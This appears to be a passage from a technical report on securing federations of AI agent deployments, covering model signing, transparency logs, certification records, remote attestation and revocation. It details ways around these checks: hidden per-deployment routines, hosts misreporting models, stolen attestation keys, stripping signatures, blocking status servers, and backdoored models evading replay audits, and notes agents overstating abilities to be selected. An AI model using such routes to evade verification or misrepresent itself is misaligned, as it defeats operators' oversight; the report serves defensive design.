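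Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are harder to check by rebuilding. Repeating the training of a large model is very expensive and may not give identical weights. In practice, the rebuilders would take the weights as a fixed input and identify them by digest. They could confirm that the package contains those weights, but not how the weights were produced.

### What a signed model covers

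A standard for signing that input already exists. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The signing tool hashes every file in the model, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest once. The signature can cover the weights, configuration, datasets and tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. An attacker then can't combine genuine weights with an altered tokenizer. The signer can use an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore.

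These are the parts of a model, but an agent also has system prompts, tool definitions, permission rules and a program that calls the tools. The description doesn't mention these. The manifest is a list of files, so an operator could probably add them to it and use one signature to cover the combination that the certifier tested. A list of files can't cover the memory that an agent builds up after installation, or a model that another company hosts and can replace without notice. An individual Internet draft by Sharif goes further by proposing signatures that tie each output to the model version, training data and deployment configuration behind it.

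Signing a model also doesn't create a public record of what the signer has signed. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used the format for all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Customers who follow its instructions download NVIDIA's certificate and check the signature, without consulting a public log. This establishes that NVIDIA's key signed the model, but not that other customers received the same one.

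### How a log proves what it contains

A log that many deployments rely on must support efficient proofs that it contains a given entry and that nobody has changed the older entries. Most transparency logs do this with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes.

Take a log with eight entries. The log's operator hashes each entry, giving h1 to h8. It then hashes neighbouring pairs, so that h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4), and hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

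root = H(h1234, h5678)

The operator signs this root together with the number of entries. Changing any entry would change the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier calculates h3 from the entry itself and works upwards:

1. h34 = H(h3, h4)
2. h1234 = H(h12, h34)
3. root = H(h1234, h5678)

If the result equals the signed root, the log contains the entry. This is an inclusion proof. Each further hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For a million entries, that is at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The documentation of Quipu-Log, a small logging project, gives the same figure. A billion entries would need at most 30 hashes.

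A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a monitor saved the root, H(h1234, h56), when the log had six entries. The log now has eight, and its operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The monitor first recomputes the old root from h1234 and h56 and compares it with the saved copy. It then computes H(h1234, H(h56, h78)) and compares that with the new signed root. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. If someone had edited entry 2, h1234 would be different and one of the comparisons would fail.

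### Split histories and witnesses

Both proofs depend on the root, and a dishonest log operator can give different roots to different people. Suppose the platform operator also runs the log, and a government orders it to secretly send an altered release to one member, deployment 17. The operator keeps two trees, showing deployment 17 the one that contains the altered release and everyone else the one without it. Each tree only grows, so both pass every inclusion and consistency check. Anyone who compares the two roots can detect the fraud immediately.

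Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed and requires a consistency proof from that root before signing a new one. It doesn't need to judge the entries. An honest witness that has signed one of the two trees after they diverge will refuse to sign the other. Verifiers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

With five witnesses and a threshold of k signatures, two conflicting roots need 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − 5 witnesses must have signed both. If k is 3, one dishonest witness is enough to support a split history. If k is 4, three witnesses must be dishonest, but two going offline will stop every deployment from accepting a new root. A threshold of 2 gives no protection against this attack, because the log's operator can show one tree to two honest witnesses and the other tree to two more.

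Members of the federation are natural witnesses because a split would harm them. Like the key holders, they should not all be within reach of the same court. The Sigstore threat analysis assumes that several monitors compare roots with one another, but an operator can't count on having such a group unless somebody recruits and runs it.

### Who has to watch the log

A transparency log can expose a secret release targeted at deployment 17 only if the deployment's verifier rejects releases that are missing from the log. Otherwise, the operator can leave the altered release out of the log. Sigstore's *Security model* requires client software to reject any certificate that is not in the certificate log, and an agent platform needs an equally strict rule for its releases.

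With a strict verifier, the altered release has a public log entry, but no one will notice it unless someone reads the log. The same page warns that misbehaviour by Rekor and Fulcio may go undetected if no third party monitors the logs. The platform operator's staff are poor monitors here because the order that compels the release may also require them to keep quiet.

Suppose a member organisation checks the log every hour, compares each entry under the operator's identity with the list of announced releases, and finds a digest that is not on the list. The organisation can't tell from the entry what the file does, because a Rekor-style entry holds a digest, a signature and a certificate but not the package. It can ask the operator for the file, and a refusal would be a good reason to stop upgrading.

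Monitoring the log works only if unexplained entries are rare. If the operator signs 40 test builds a day under the same identity, nobody will investigate each one. Signing certified releases under a separate identity would help. Deployment 17 might also install the altered release within a minute, before a monitor that checks once an hour notices it. Verifiers could wait until a release has been in the log for a day, but this would also delay urgent fixes by a day.

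The operator also has ways around the log. It could ship an update that removes the check, although that update would need its own log entry. If prompts and permission rules reach deployments as unlogged settings, it could change those without a special release. Most seriously, it could give every deployment the same version 4.4, with a hidden routine that runs only on deployment 17. The log would then show one ordinary release. A log can lead a coerced operator to give the altered code to everyone, but somebody still has to find the routine by reading the source and rebuilding the package.

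There isn't much evidence that people monitor these logs. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (December 2025) described work to make Sigstore's monitoring tool ready for production. A hosted service that would send alerts to subscribers was still a next step, though users of the Go programming language already had one. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study of Sigstore's users, participants valued being able to audit signatures. Six raised constraints of the log, and one mentioned the burden of monitoring it. There could be only one such complaint because monitoring is easy, or because few participants did any.

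Public logs also help attackers, who have used web certificate logs to find and target newly registered domains, according to *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026). If a federation's log lists the member behind each custom tool, attackers can see which organisation runs which tool. Logging only the operator's releases would reveal much less.

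### The 2016 order to Apple

A US magistrate judge signed an order of roughly this kind on 16 February 2016. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to disable the feature that could automatically erase the data on one seized iPhone, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove the software's delays between attempts.

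The order suggested that Apple supply a signed software file that would run from the phone's temporary memory and leave the installed operating system unchanged. The file would include the phone's unique identifier so that it would load only on that phone. Apple could use another method if the government agreed, and it had five business days to ask for relief.

Apple objected, and the court never settled the dispute. On 28 March the government reported that it had accessed the data without Apple's help, and the judge vacated the order the next day (Choi, 2017). In a similar case in New York, magistrate judge Orenstein (2016) had already refused the government's request, holding that it had not shown that the All Writs Act allowed such an order. The two cases leave it unclear how much help a US court can order a company to give, and they provide little evidence about courts elsewhere.

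The order doesn't mention transparency logs, and a log would probably have changed little for this phone, because the dispute was already public and the government held the device. Even if iPhones had refused any system software without a log entry, Apple could have logged the file, the phone would have accepted it, and the phone's owner could have done nothing about it. The file would also have loaded through a recovery mode, so a check in the ordinary updater alone would have missed it. An agent platform therefore needs the same check in its recovery installer as in its updater.

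A federation is a more favourable case because the owner controls Deployment 17, and the altered release has to arrive as an update that the owner's verifier can reject. If the order is secret, a log entry may be the owner's only warning. The operator could also truthfully tell the court that it cannot deliver the release without leaving a public trace. It is unclear whether a court would accept that or order the operator to weaken the verifiers first.

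## Certifying a version and proving that a deployment runs it

If deployment 17 installs version 4.3 through a strict verifier, its administrator knows where the package came from and that it appears in a public log. The other members still don't know whether anyone tested 4.3, or whether deployment 17 is running it a month later. To find out, they need a record of what the certifier approved and evidence from the running machine to compare with it.

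### What a certification record contains

A verifier can't act on the bare statement that 4.3 is certified. A usable record would have these fields:

| Field | Contents for version 4.3 |
|---|---|
| Subject | Digests of the program, model weights, system prompt, tools and permission rules |
| Permitted changes | Settings that a member may alter, with limits |
| Requirements | Name and version of the rules, such as "no payment without approval" |
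| Evidence | Digest of the test suite, the results, the date and the settings used |
| Certifier | Name and signature |
| Validity | Issue date and expiry date |
| Status | Where to find the current signed status |

The subject has to include the prompt and permission rules for the same reason that a release signature does, but it should not be a digest of every setting. Each of the 200 deployments has its own database address and probably a few tools of its own, so each would count as a separate, untested version. The certifier therefore has to decide which settings can change without invalidating its test results. Changing the database address is usually harmless, but if deployments could add any tool, the certification would mean very little.

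A version's status has to stay outside its signed record. If the record for 4.2 contained "status: valid", a deployment could keep showing that copy after the operator revoked the version. The record should instead point to a separate status statement that the certifier signs again every day or so, much like TUF's timestamp metadata. The expiry date is needed because a version that resisted every known attack in January may not resist the ones that people invent by December.

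### How a record becomes false while every hash matches

Suppose version 4.3 calls a model that another company hosts. The package contains only the model's name, in a configuration file. The certifier tests 4.3 in March. In May the provider retrains the model but keeps the name, and the new model follows instructions hidden in a message more often. Nothing on the deployment's disk has changed, so every digest still matches, but the test results no longer describe the agent. The same can happen with a system prompt that the platform fetches from a server at the start of each session, or with a tool that runs on someone else's machine.

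Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, acknowledges that for closed-source models and tools, the proposed digest covers only a public description (name, version and interface), and the provider can change the implementation behind it. *ANS v2* (2026), a draft that individual authors submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, describes a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model while its certificate stays valid.

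Local hashing can't fix this. The operator can require a dated model version that the provider promises not to alter, but members must trust the provider to keep that promise. The certifier can also save the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, repeat the prompts every week and investigate if the answers drift. In either case, the record should show which parts it identifies by digest and which only by name, so that members know which parts the evidence covers.

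### Four proposals for agents

Agent Name Service (ANS) is the furthest along. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposed a directory with a registration authority, which checks an agent's identity and submitted details against the directory's policies before a certificate authority issues a certificate, and again at each renewal. The second version, in the IETF draft, ties every agent to an internet domain name. The registration authority confirms that the applicant controls the domain and issues two certificates, one for the server and one for a name that combines the domain with a version number. It also records each event in a transparency log. According to the IETF draft, these mechanisms together prove which version someone declared and when. The second certificate attaches a version label to an identity, but nobody has to test the version before it is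 issued.

GoDaddy, which sells domain names, runs a live ANS registry. A new version requires a new name and a new identity certificate. GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* says the registry revokes the old certificate immediately, but its *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* describes a grace period of 24 to 72 hours.

The interface in GoDaddy's *Revocation* takes one agent's identifier and one of seven reasons. It adds the agent's certificate to a revocation list, flags the agent's entry in the registry and returns the domain records that still need deleting. The reasons include key compromise, withdrawn privileges and the end of operations, but none of the seven means a version failed its tests. The interface also rejects "superseded" from outside callers because GoDaddy reserves it for an internal process. In the invented federation, each deployment would have its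 own domain and therefore its own ANS name, so withdrawing version 4.2 would take 140 calls.

GoDaddy awards registered agents a badge, but the registry confirms only who owns the domain and, with extended verification, which organisation is behind it. A fraudster can buy a domain too, yet Zawya's *GoDaddy creates global trusted identity naming system for AI agents*, which carries the company's announcement, presents the badge as a way to tell vetted agents from potentially malicious ones. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* also raises the domain industry's commercial interest in these schemes. GoDaddy may end up with less control over the standard, because the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, took in the Agent Name Service (ANS) on 10 November 2026, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026).

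AgentFacts is a signed document that certifies a description of an agent. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes it along with an index called NANDA, whose entries take at most 120 bytes and point to the longer AgentFacts documents. Each document lists an agent's addresses, skills, version label and security requirements, and can include evaluations by outside auditors. A member could choose to accept only agents with two independent audits. However, the format also allows self-certification, and a signature from the agent's own maker doesn't make its claims more likely to be true. The paper sets revocation in under a second as a design goal, but the prototype is only partly built, and the paper reports no test of revocation speed across a working network.

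*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the record in the table above. A publisher submits a manifest of the agent's capabilities, permissions and dependencies, and the registry stores the manifest under its digest. Anyone who tests the agent can attach an evidence record with the version, manifest digest, test method, inputs, random seeds and outputs. A separate append-only list records when a version becomes active, deprecated, retired or revoked, and why. By default, the registry must not return revoked versions in lookups. AgentHub has no certifier to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

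AgentHub is still a research prototype. Pautsch and colleagues tested only whether it helps users find the right agent, using 8 agents and 24 queries. A text search put the right agent first 83% of the time. Adding a stage that interviewed the leading candidates lowered this to 74%, although the right agent was in the top three more often. The researchers also noticed agents overstating their abilities to get selected, which is a good reason not to rely on an agent's description of itself.

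*Who really built that?* (Red Hat, 2026) describes a way to sign agent cards, the files that give other agents an agent's address and skills. An automated build signs the card through Sigstore, and a tool called Rossoctl checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry before the card becomes active. A separate system confirms that the card belongs to the program presenting it. Red Hat points out that neither check shows that the agent has the skills it claims.

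Rossoctl blocks a card with a bad signature but accepts one with no signature, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An attacker who can replace a card could therefore get past the Sigstore check by deleting the signature. An operator that copies this design should set a date after which it will reject unsigned cards.

| System | What it certifies | Does anyone test the version? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
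| ANS | Identity, with a declared version | No | Live registry at GoDaddy |
| AgentFacts | Description | Optional outside audits | Partly built prototype |
| AgentHub | Description of one version, with linked evidence | Testers can attach results | Research prototype |
| Red Hat's signed cards | Origin of a description | No | Open-source work, not a supported product |

### Binding tools and models to a certificate

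Zhou's paper tries to make a certificate lapse as soon as an agent's abilities change. The certificate names the model and includes a single digest of the agent's tools:

H = SHA-256(list of each tool's name, version, code digest and permissions)

Before an agent uses a protected resource, the verifier recomputes H from the current tools and refuses access if the result differs from the value in the certificate. Adding a web browser to an agent certified for writing code would change H, but a new user message would not, because H doesn't cover conversations or memories. Members who don't want to reveal their tools to competitors can use a variant that proves facts about the certificate without showing all of it. Verification then takes about 14 milliseconds instead of 0.1.

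Zhou tested the system on a research assistant made of five agents that called real Claude models. In 90 ordinary runs with 630 tool calls, it raised no false alarms and added about 10 milliseconds to runs of about a minute. It also detected all seven staged attacks, including an added tool, a tool with altered code and a switched model. A standard access-token system and ordinary activity logs detected none of them, but neither is designed to detect such changes.

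The test of the switched model was easy because the system only had to compare two names: the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4, and the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5. A dishonest host would report the certified name. It could also submit the approved list of tools while running others. Zhou assumes that attackers can take over agents but not the organisations that run them or the authorities that issue certificates. In a federation, however, the organisation that runs a deployment may itself cheat.

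The paper proposes replay to detect a host that lies about its model. An auditor reruns a recorded request on the declared model and counts the characters that match the recorded answer at the same position, as a share of the longer answer's length. Zhou measured how well nine models from seven providers reproduced their own answers at the least random setting. Average scores ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Answers from different models scored 0.114 on average, so an honest Kimi deployment is hard to distinguish from one running a different model. Kimi's low score is partly due to the measure, because one extra word near the start of an answer shifts almost every later character out of position.

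Zhou's best cut-off was 0.146. At that value, the share of honest pairs that fail and the share of dishonest pairs that pass add up to about 43%, so a single comparison is weak evidence. Zhou also trained nine backdoored models from three small open models and detected them in about 99% of tests, even with only ten prompts. These backdoors were easy to detect because they also changed the models' ordinary answers. Zhou leaves open whether stealthier substitutions can be detected.

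The paper also derives a limit on what a cheat can hide. If a substituted model gives a noticeably different answer with probability p, it passes n independent replays with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives the largest p that is still plausible at 99% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

For n = 200, p is about 2.3%. On a deployment that handles 10,000 requests a day, a perfect audit would be consistent with up to about 230 altered answers a day. This limit is useful against a cheaper model substituted to save money, but not against a backdoor triggered by a single secret phrase. The limit holds only if every replay passes. If an unaltered model fails 10% of replays, it passes 50 in a row with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

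Zhou expects replay to catch a provider that changes a hosted model without notice. This works only if the original answer predates the change, because the answers will agree if the deployment and the auditor both call the new model. Auditors of hosted models therefore need the answers saved at certification.

When four agents pass work along a chain and an auditor can't check the second, replaying the third shows only that it processed its input faithfully. That input may already be corrupt. A federation that wants to rely on replay would therefore need every member in the chain to take part.

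### Matter's ledger of certified versions

Matter is a smart-home standard that lets lamps, locks and thermostats from different makers work together, and it already has a process for certifying and revoking individual software versions. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry body behind Matter, maintains the Distributed Compliance Ledger, a public database with copies held by several organisations.

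A manufacturer adds an entry for each software version of a product, with the version number and, if it distributes updates this way, the download address and a checksum of the file. The manufacturer can't certify its own entry, so an account with the certification centre role does that and records the date and certificate number. The same role can later revoke the certification, giving a date and a reason, and the earlier entries remain in the history. If version 2 of a lock has a flaw, the certification centre can revoke its certification without affecting version 3 or the manufacturer's keys. With a similar ledger, the operator of the invented federation could withdraw 4.2 with one entry instead of 140.

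The ledger is less useful for checking which firmware a particular lock is running. When a device joins a home network, it signs a random challenge with a key installed at the factory, which proves its make and model. Matter's message format includes an optional field for firmware information. Without that information, the device only reports its own version number, and a hacked lock can report a certified one. The ledger also can't disconnect a device by itself. The apps and hubs that control the devices have to look up the status and act on it.

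Matter's approach carries over well to the part of an agent platform that the operator ships, but less well to the rest. This is because one checksum covers most of what determines a lamp's behaviour, whereas an agent's behaviour also depends on local settings, memory and perhaps a hosted model.

### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation replaces a deployment's claim about its own version with a statement signed by hardware. For example, deployment 17 could present such a statement when connecting to deployment 80, whose verifier accepts only certified versions.

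1. Deployment 80 sends a fresh random number as a challenge.
2. Deployment 17's hardware retrieves the measurement that it built up as the machine started. Before each component ran, the machine hashed it and combined the result with the previous value: M₁ = H(M₀, H(operating system)), then M₂ = H(M₁, H(platform)), then M₃ = H(M₂, H(prompt and permission rules)).
3. The hardware signs the random number, M₃ and a digest of the public key that deployment 17 will use for the connection. The signing key never leaves the hardware.
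4. Deployment 80 checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key back to the chip's manufacturer. It also checks that the chip's own firmware is recent enough.
5. It compares M₃ with the values in current certification records. If one matches, it accepts the connection, but only under the public key from step 3.

If someone edits the system prompt, M₃ changes, and no later component can restore the approved value, because that would require finding an input that produces a chosen hash. The random number prevents deployment 17 from replaying a statement it made before the edit. The public key in step 3 prevents a dishonest machine from forwarding the challenge to an honest one and passing off the answer as its own.

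This closes the gap in Nguyen and Husain's experiment, where the code that measured the agent ran in the same process as the agent. The proof also depends heavily on what the machine measures. If the platform loads its prompt from a database an hour after starting, M₃ won't cover the prompt unless the measured code checks its digest first. The measurement also doesn't show whether an attacker has since exploited a flaw in the running program. A genuine copy of 4.2 gives a valid attestation, which is why step 5 needs current records. The hosted model is on another company's machine, which would have to provide its own attestation, and Zhou notes that most language model hosts don't offer the necessary hardware.

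### What the hardware has to guarantee

Deployment 80 relies on the manufacturer to certify only keys inside genuine chips, to keep those keys secret and to isolate the measured software from the rest of the machine. Researchers have broken both the secrecy and the isolation several times.

In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) exploited a flaw in how Intel processors run instructions ahead of time. Using software alone, they read protected memory and extracted a machine's attestation key. An attacker with that key can sign a false statement about any program. Intel issued fixes, and verifiers can refuse machines that haven't installed them.

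*TEE.fail* (2025), by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes a weakness that is harder to fix. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory, built from parts costing less than $1,000, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Because the encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same output, they could use patterns in the traffic to recover attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. They also used forged attestations to undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. Intel and AMD do not include physical attacks of this kind among the threats their products defend against.

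That exclusion may be reasonable for a customer who rents a machine from a large cloud company and doesn't expect its staff to tamper with the memory. It is much less reasonable in a federation, where the organisation under suspicion often owns the machine and its administrator has physical access, full control and as much time as they like. The operator could require members to run their deployments with an approved cloud company, so that a member who wants to cheat can't open the server, but the members would then depend on that company. The operator should also admit only one deployment for each hardware key, or someone with a single stolen key could use it to vouch for dozens of false deployments.

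### Apple's public list of releases

In deployment 80's check, the operator supplies the approved values and could secretly add one for an altered release. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which uses servers with Apple's own chips to run AI requests too demanding for a phone, makes such an addition public.

According to *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), Apple enters the measurement of every production release in an append-only transparency log. A user's device encrypts its request only to the keys of servers that attest to a measurement in the log, so a server running an unlisted release can't read the request. Apple also promised to publish the software images for researchers to inspect, either within 90 days of the log entry or when the related device updates come out, whichever is sooner. Outsiders can therefore see almost at once that a new release exists, but it may process requests for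 weeks before they can examine it.

Users still have to trust Apple for a lot, because it designs the chips, writes the software and issues the certificates for the servers' keys. If someone compelled Apple to certify a key from outside a genuine server, a phone could not detect this directly. Apple's main safeguard is a physical inspection of the servers when they reach the data centre, observed by someone from outside the company.

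A federation could copy the public list fairly easily. Each deployment would accept a peer only if the peer's measurement appeared in both a log that the members monitor and a current certification record. But Apple owns all the servers in its service and keeps strangers away from them, which an agent platform's operator can't do for machines in 60 organisations.

### Whether any agent platform combines these functions

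As of late 2026, no publicly documented agent platform appears to sign releases, certify tested versions and require both for admission to a federation. Each of the four proposals above lacks at least one of these parts, though a private platform might combine all three.

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five agent registries, which have similar gaps. The registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, verifies publishers but stores only descriptions, leaving the security of the code to package repositories. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID applies access rules within a company's own directory. The paper compares the registries on security, authentication, scalability and maintenance, but does not cover whether anyone had tested the version on offer. Several of its authors also designed NANDA, one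 of the five registries, so its assessment of NANDA is not independent.

The nearest step may be an experimental feature of the identity system that Red Hat uses. Red Hat reports that the feature refuses to give an identity to any program whose software image is unsigned. If a platform required these identities for every connection, only programs with signed images could connect. To require certification as well, the operator would have to replace the signature check with a check that the image is on the current list of certified versions, and the list would have to reach every verifier quickly enough for the check to be useful.

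## Ways to revoke a version or a deployment across a federation

When an operator cuts off a deployment for sending abusive requests, the other deployments in the federation keep accepting its requests until their verifiers learn of the decision. A verifier can download a list of revoked credentials, check each credential's status when it arrives, or accept only short-lived credentials and rely on the operator not to renew a bad one.

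### Lists, live queries and short-lived credentials

A revocation list is a signed file that names the credentials the operator has withdrawn. Clawdentity's *Revocation Model* describes an identity system for AI agents in which a central registry signs the list and each member's proxy (the program that screens incoming requests) keeps a copy. By default, the proxy fetches a new copy every 300 seconds. Checking a request against the local copy is fast, but the copy can be up to five minutes out of date.

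With a live query, the verifier checks the credential with a status server before accepting it. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026), an individual Internet draft, recommends a query on every interaction because a revoked agent can do a lot of damage between checks. The draft gives the status server 60 seconds to reflect a revocation, so even a live answer can be a minute out of date. Each query also delays the request and reveals to the server's operator which deployments are talking to each other. To avoid this, the calling deployment can fetch a signed, dated status itself and attach it to its requests, a technique called stapling. The verifier then needs a limit on how old a status it will accept.

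Short-lived credentials need no status check. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers five-minute tokens that an agent must keep refreshing, but notes that refreshing also adds delay and judges the delay of a live status check acceptable in most cases. Expiry also protects only verifiers that check the date. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the undefended system never checked it, and stopped 54% of requests with expired certificates only because the model happened to refuse them.

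The table compares the costs for 200 deployments that each make 2 requests a second.

| Method | Longest delay after the operator acts | Daily load on the operator | If the operator's server fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, fetched every 300 seconds | 5 minutes | 57,600 downloads | Verifiers use old copies |
| Live query on every request | 1 minute | 34.6 million queries | Verifiers have no answer |
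| Five-minute credentials | 5 minutes | 57,600 renewals | Credentials run out within 5 minutes |
| One-hour credentials | 1 hour | 4,800 renewals | Credentials run out within an hour |

Clocks that disagree make the delays longer. Sharif allows clocks to differ by up to 5 minutes, which could double the life of a 5-minute credential.

The operator can also push a notice to every verifier as soon as it revokes a version or deployment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*, the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, has approved three final specifications for sending such notices between systems. A pushed notice can arrive within seconds, but a verifier that misses one won't detect the loss, so it still needs a revocation list or an expiry date as a fallback.

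Combining methods is probably best for most federations. Ratify's *Revocation*, the documentation of a protocol for delegating authority to agents, suggests using credentials that expire after an hour, plus a revocation list for emergencies. The list normally takes effect within about a minute, and if it fails completely, the revoked credential still expires within the hour.

### When the status service does not answer

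A verifier that can't get a fresh status must either accept the connection (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). Clawdentity lets each member choose between the two.

If verifiers fail open, an attacker whose deployment has been revoked can keep using it by blocking their connection to the status server. This works until the credential expires, and Sharif allows persistent agents to have certificates that last up to 365 days. If verifiers fail closed, an attacker who takes down the operator's status server for long enough can stop all 200 deployments from working together. An ordinary outage can do the same.

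Ratify takes a middle course with two time limits. For a server that receives requests from other programs, it recommends fetching the revocation list every 60 seconds and, if a fetch fails, tolerating a copy up to 300 seconds old. After that, the verifier rejects the request. For machines that are often offline, it recommends limits of 5 minutes and 1 hour. In an attack, the second limit applies, because the attacker can make every fetch fail. An operator using the server settings can therefore promise revocation only within five minutes, even if it advertises "within a minute".

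Five minutes is a short time to repair a server, but an operator could place copies of the revocation list on servers run by several companies. The list is signed, so anyone can host a copy without being able to alter it. Verifiers could also set different age limits for different actions. A deployment with a 20-minute-old list might still answer questions about its catalogue but refuse to place orders. Immediately refusing all requests seems justified only where a single bad request could do serious harm.

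Sharif is stricter about the kill switch, a web address through which an authorised person can halt an agent directly. If the address is unreachable, the platform must treat the agent as revoked. Read literally, this rule lets an attacker halt any agent by taking down a single server.

### The exposure window, stage by stage

Suppose the abusive deployment sends a total of 2 requests a second across its peers. The times in this table are invented, except for the 300-second refresh.

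| Stage | Duration | Requests sent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone notices the abuse | 2 hours | 14,400 |
| Decision: the operator checks and decides | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| Publication: the operator signs and posts the new list | 1 minute | 120 |
| Cached status: verifiers still hold the old list | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 600 |
| Work already under way | Until the tasks end or someone stops them | No new ones |

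The exposure window lasts up to 2 hours 36 minutes, with up to 18,720 requests. If verifiers rely only on one-hour credentials, a deployment that renewed its credential just before the decision can make up to 7,200 further requests (2 per second × 3,600 seconds) instead of 600 (2 per second × 300 seconds).

If verifiers fetch the list at different times and the abuser spreads its requests evenly, about 300 requests will get through instead of 600. But an abuser can see which peers still respond and send all its requests to them, so an operator should plan for 600.

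Fetching the list every minute would prevent up to 480 requests, less than 3% of the total, but would multiply the downloads by five. Halving the detection time would prevent 7,200. Operators may focus too much on the refresh interval because it is easy to measure. The interval matters more when detection is fast, for example when an owner reports a stolen key before the thief has used it.

The caching stage can also last much longer than anyone intended, because a notice that arrives may never take effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide revocation into six stages:

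1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender queues a notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway, the checkpoint in front of an agent's tools, starts refusing the revoked authority.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a stated period.

The test used eight gateways, served by two receivers. With the link between one receiver and its four gateways cut, the receiver still acknowledged and stored every notice, but 112 of 225 calls went through. The experiment's layout fixed that share in advance, so it doesn't indicate how often such faults happen. But a sender who sees only acknowledgements can't tell a complete revocation from a partial one. The operator should therefore ask each verifier for a signed receipt once it has applied the new list, and contact the administrators of any verifiers whose receipts are missing.

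Work already under way is harder to deal with. Suppose that at 11:59 the abusive deployment asks deployment 80 to order goods, and the task goes into a queue. Deployment 80 applies the new list at 12:04 and refuses all further requests, but still places the order at 12:10. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list the forms in which authority can survive revocation, including queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials passed on to other agents. Cancelling the task may not stop it, because both MCP and A2A (a protocol for passing tasks between agents) treat cancellation as a request.

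Zhu and Wang propose checking authority again when an action takes effect, in this case when deployment 80 submits the order. Their protocol also records whose authority each piece of work depends on. Without that record, an administrator who wants to be safe has to delete the whole queue, including honest members' orders.

### Central revocation and local blocking

Besides the operator, any administrator can refuse a peer's requests. According to Clawdentity's documentation, an agent's owner or an administrator can revoke the agent at the registry, and every proxy rejects it after the next refresh. A recipient can't revoke another member's agent globally, but it can remove the agent from its own list of trusted peers, which blocks the agent immediately for that recipient only. During an incident, Clawdentity advises blocking the agent locally first and then having its owner or administrator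 revoke it at the registry.

This order makes sense for the abusive deployment. The first victim can protect itself within seconds, on its own judgement, and a mistaken block cuts off only one connection. But if the whole federation relied on local blocks, 199 administrators would each have to notice the abuse or hear about it, and the federation would stay exposed until the last of them acted.

Some agent projects have no central revoker. *NetClaw-to-NetClaw Federation Protocol (NCFED)* (Capobianco, 2026), an individual Internet draft, describes a protocol for agents that manage computer networks. Two organisations' agents can work together only if both organisations have recorded their consent. Either organisation can sever the link by withdrawing its consent, which also closes the connection, and can allow the link again by restoring it. The state of a delegated task survives a closed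 connection, so an administrator who severs a link should also cancel the tasks that came through it.

Three organisations were using the protocol in mid-2026, and it suits a federation of that size. Capobianco says it is meant for small numbers of peers who know each other. A federation of 200 deployments has 19,900 possible pairs (200 × 199 / 2), each needing two consents. Removing one member completely would take up to 199 separate decisions. However, a thief or court that took control of one organisation could not cut off a member everywhere.

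Local control can also be more precise than a central list. trilogyai's *Federation Without Governance Is a Loaded Gun*, an opinion post by a developer of the Open Gateway Protocol, describes separate settings for each peer and topic. An administrator can see a peer's messages in full, get summaries, let the agent reply unless something looks important, refuse politely or drop everything silently. New peers start with most topics switched off. The protocol drops unwanted messages before the agent reads them, so any hidden instructions in those messages don't reach the agent.

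A large federation probably needs both revocation by the operator and blocking by local administrators. Each verifier would accept a request only if the sender had been neither revoked by the operator nor blocked by the local administrator.

### Trust chains and trust marks in OpenID Federation

*OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is a finished standard that separates membership from certification. It was designed for login systems, but its trust mechanisms work with any protocol. Italia's *The Infrastructure of Trust* describes the standard's use in Italy's national digital identity infrastructure, where each authority answers queries about the members it has registered.

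Membership depends on a trust chain. If the invented federation used the standard, with each organisation responsible for its own deployments, deployment 17's chain would contain these signed statements:

- deployment 17's description of itself, with its public keys;
- its organisation's statement about deployment 17, which confirms those keys;
- the operator's statement about the organisation, which confirms the organisation's keys;
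- the operator's description of itself, which the verifier checks against a key it already holds.

The verifier checks each statement's signature with the keys in the next statement in the chain. Every statement has an expiry date, and the chain expires as soon as one of its statements does. If a chain's four statements have 24, 6, 12 and 48 hours left, the chain is valid for 6 hours.

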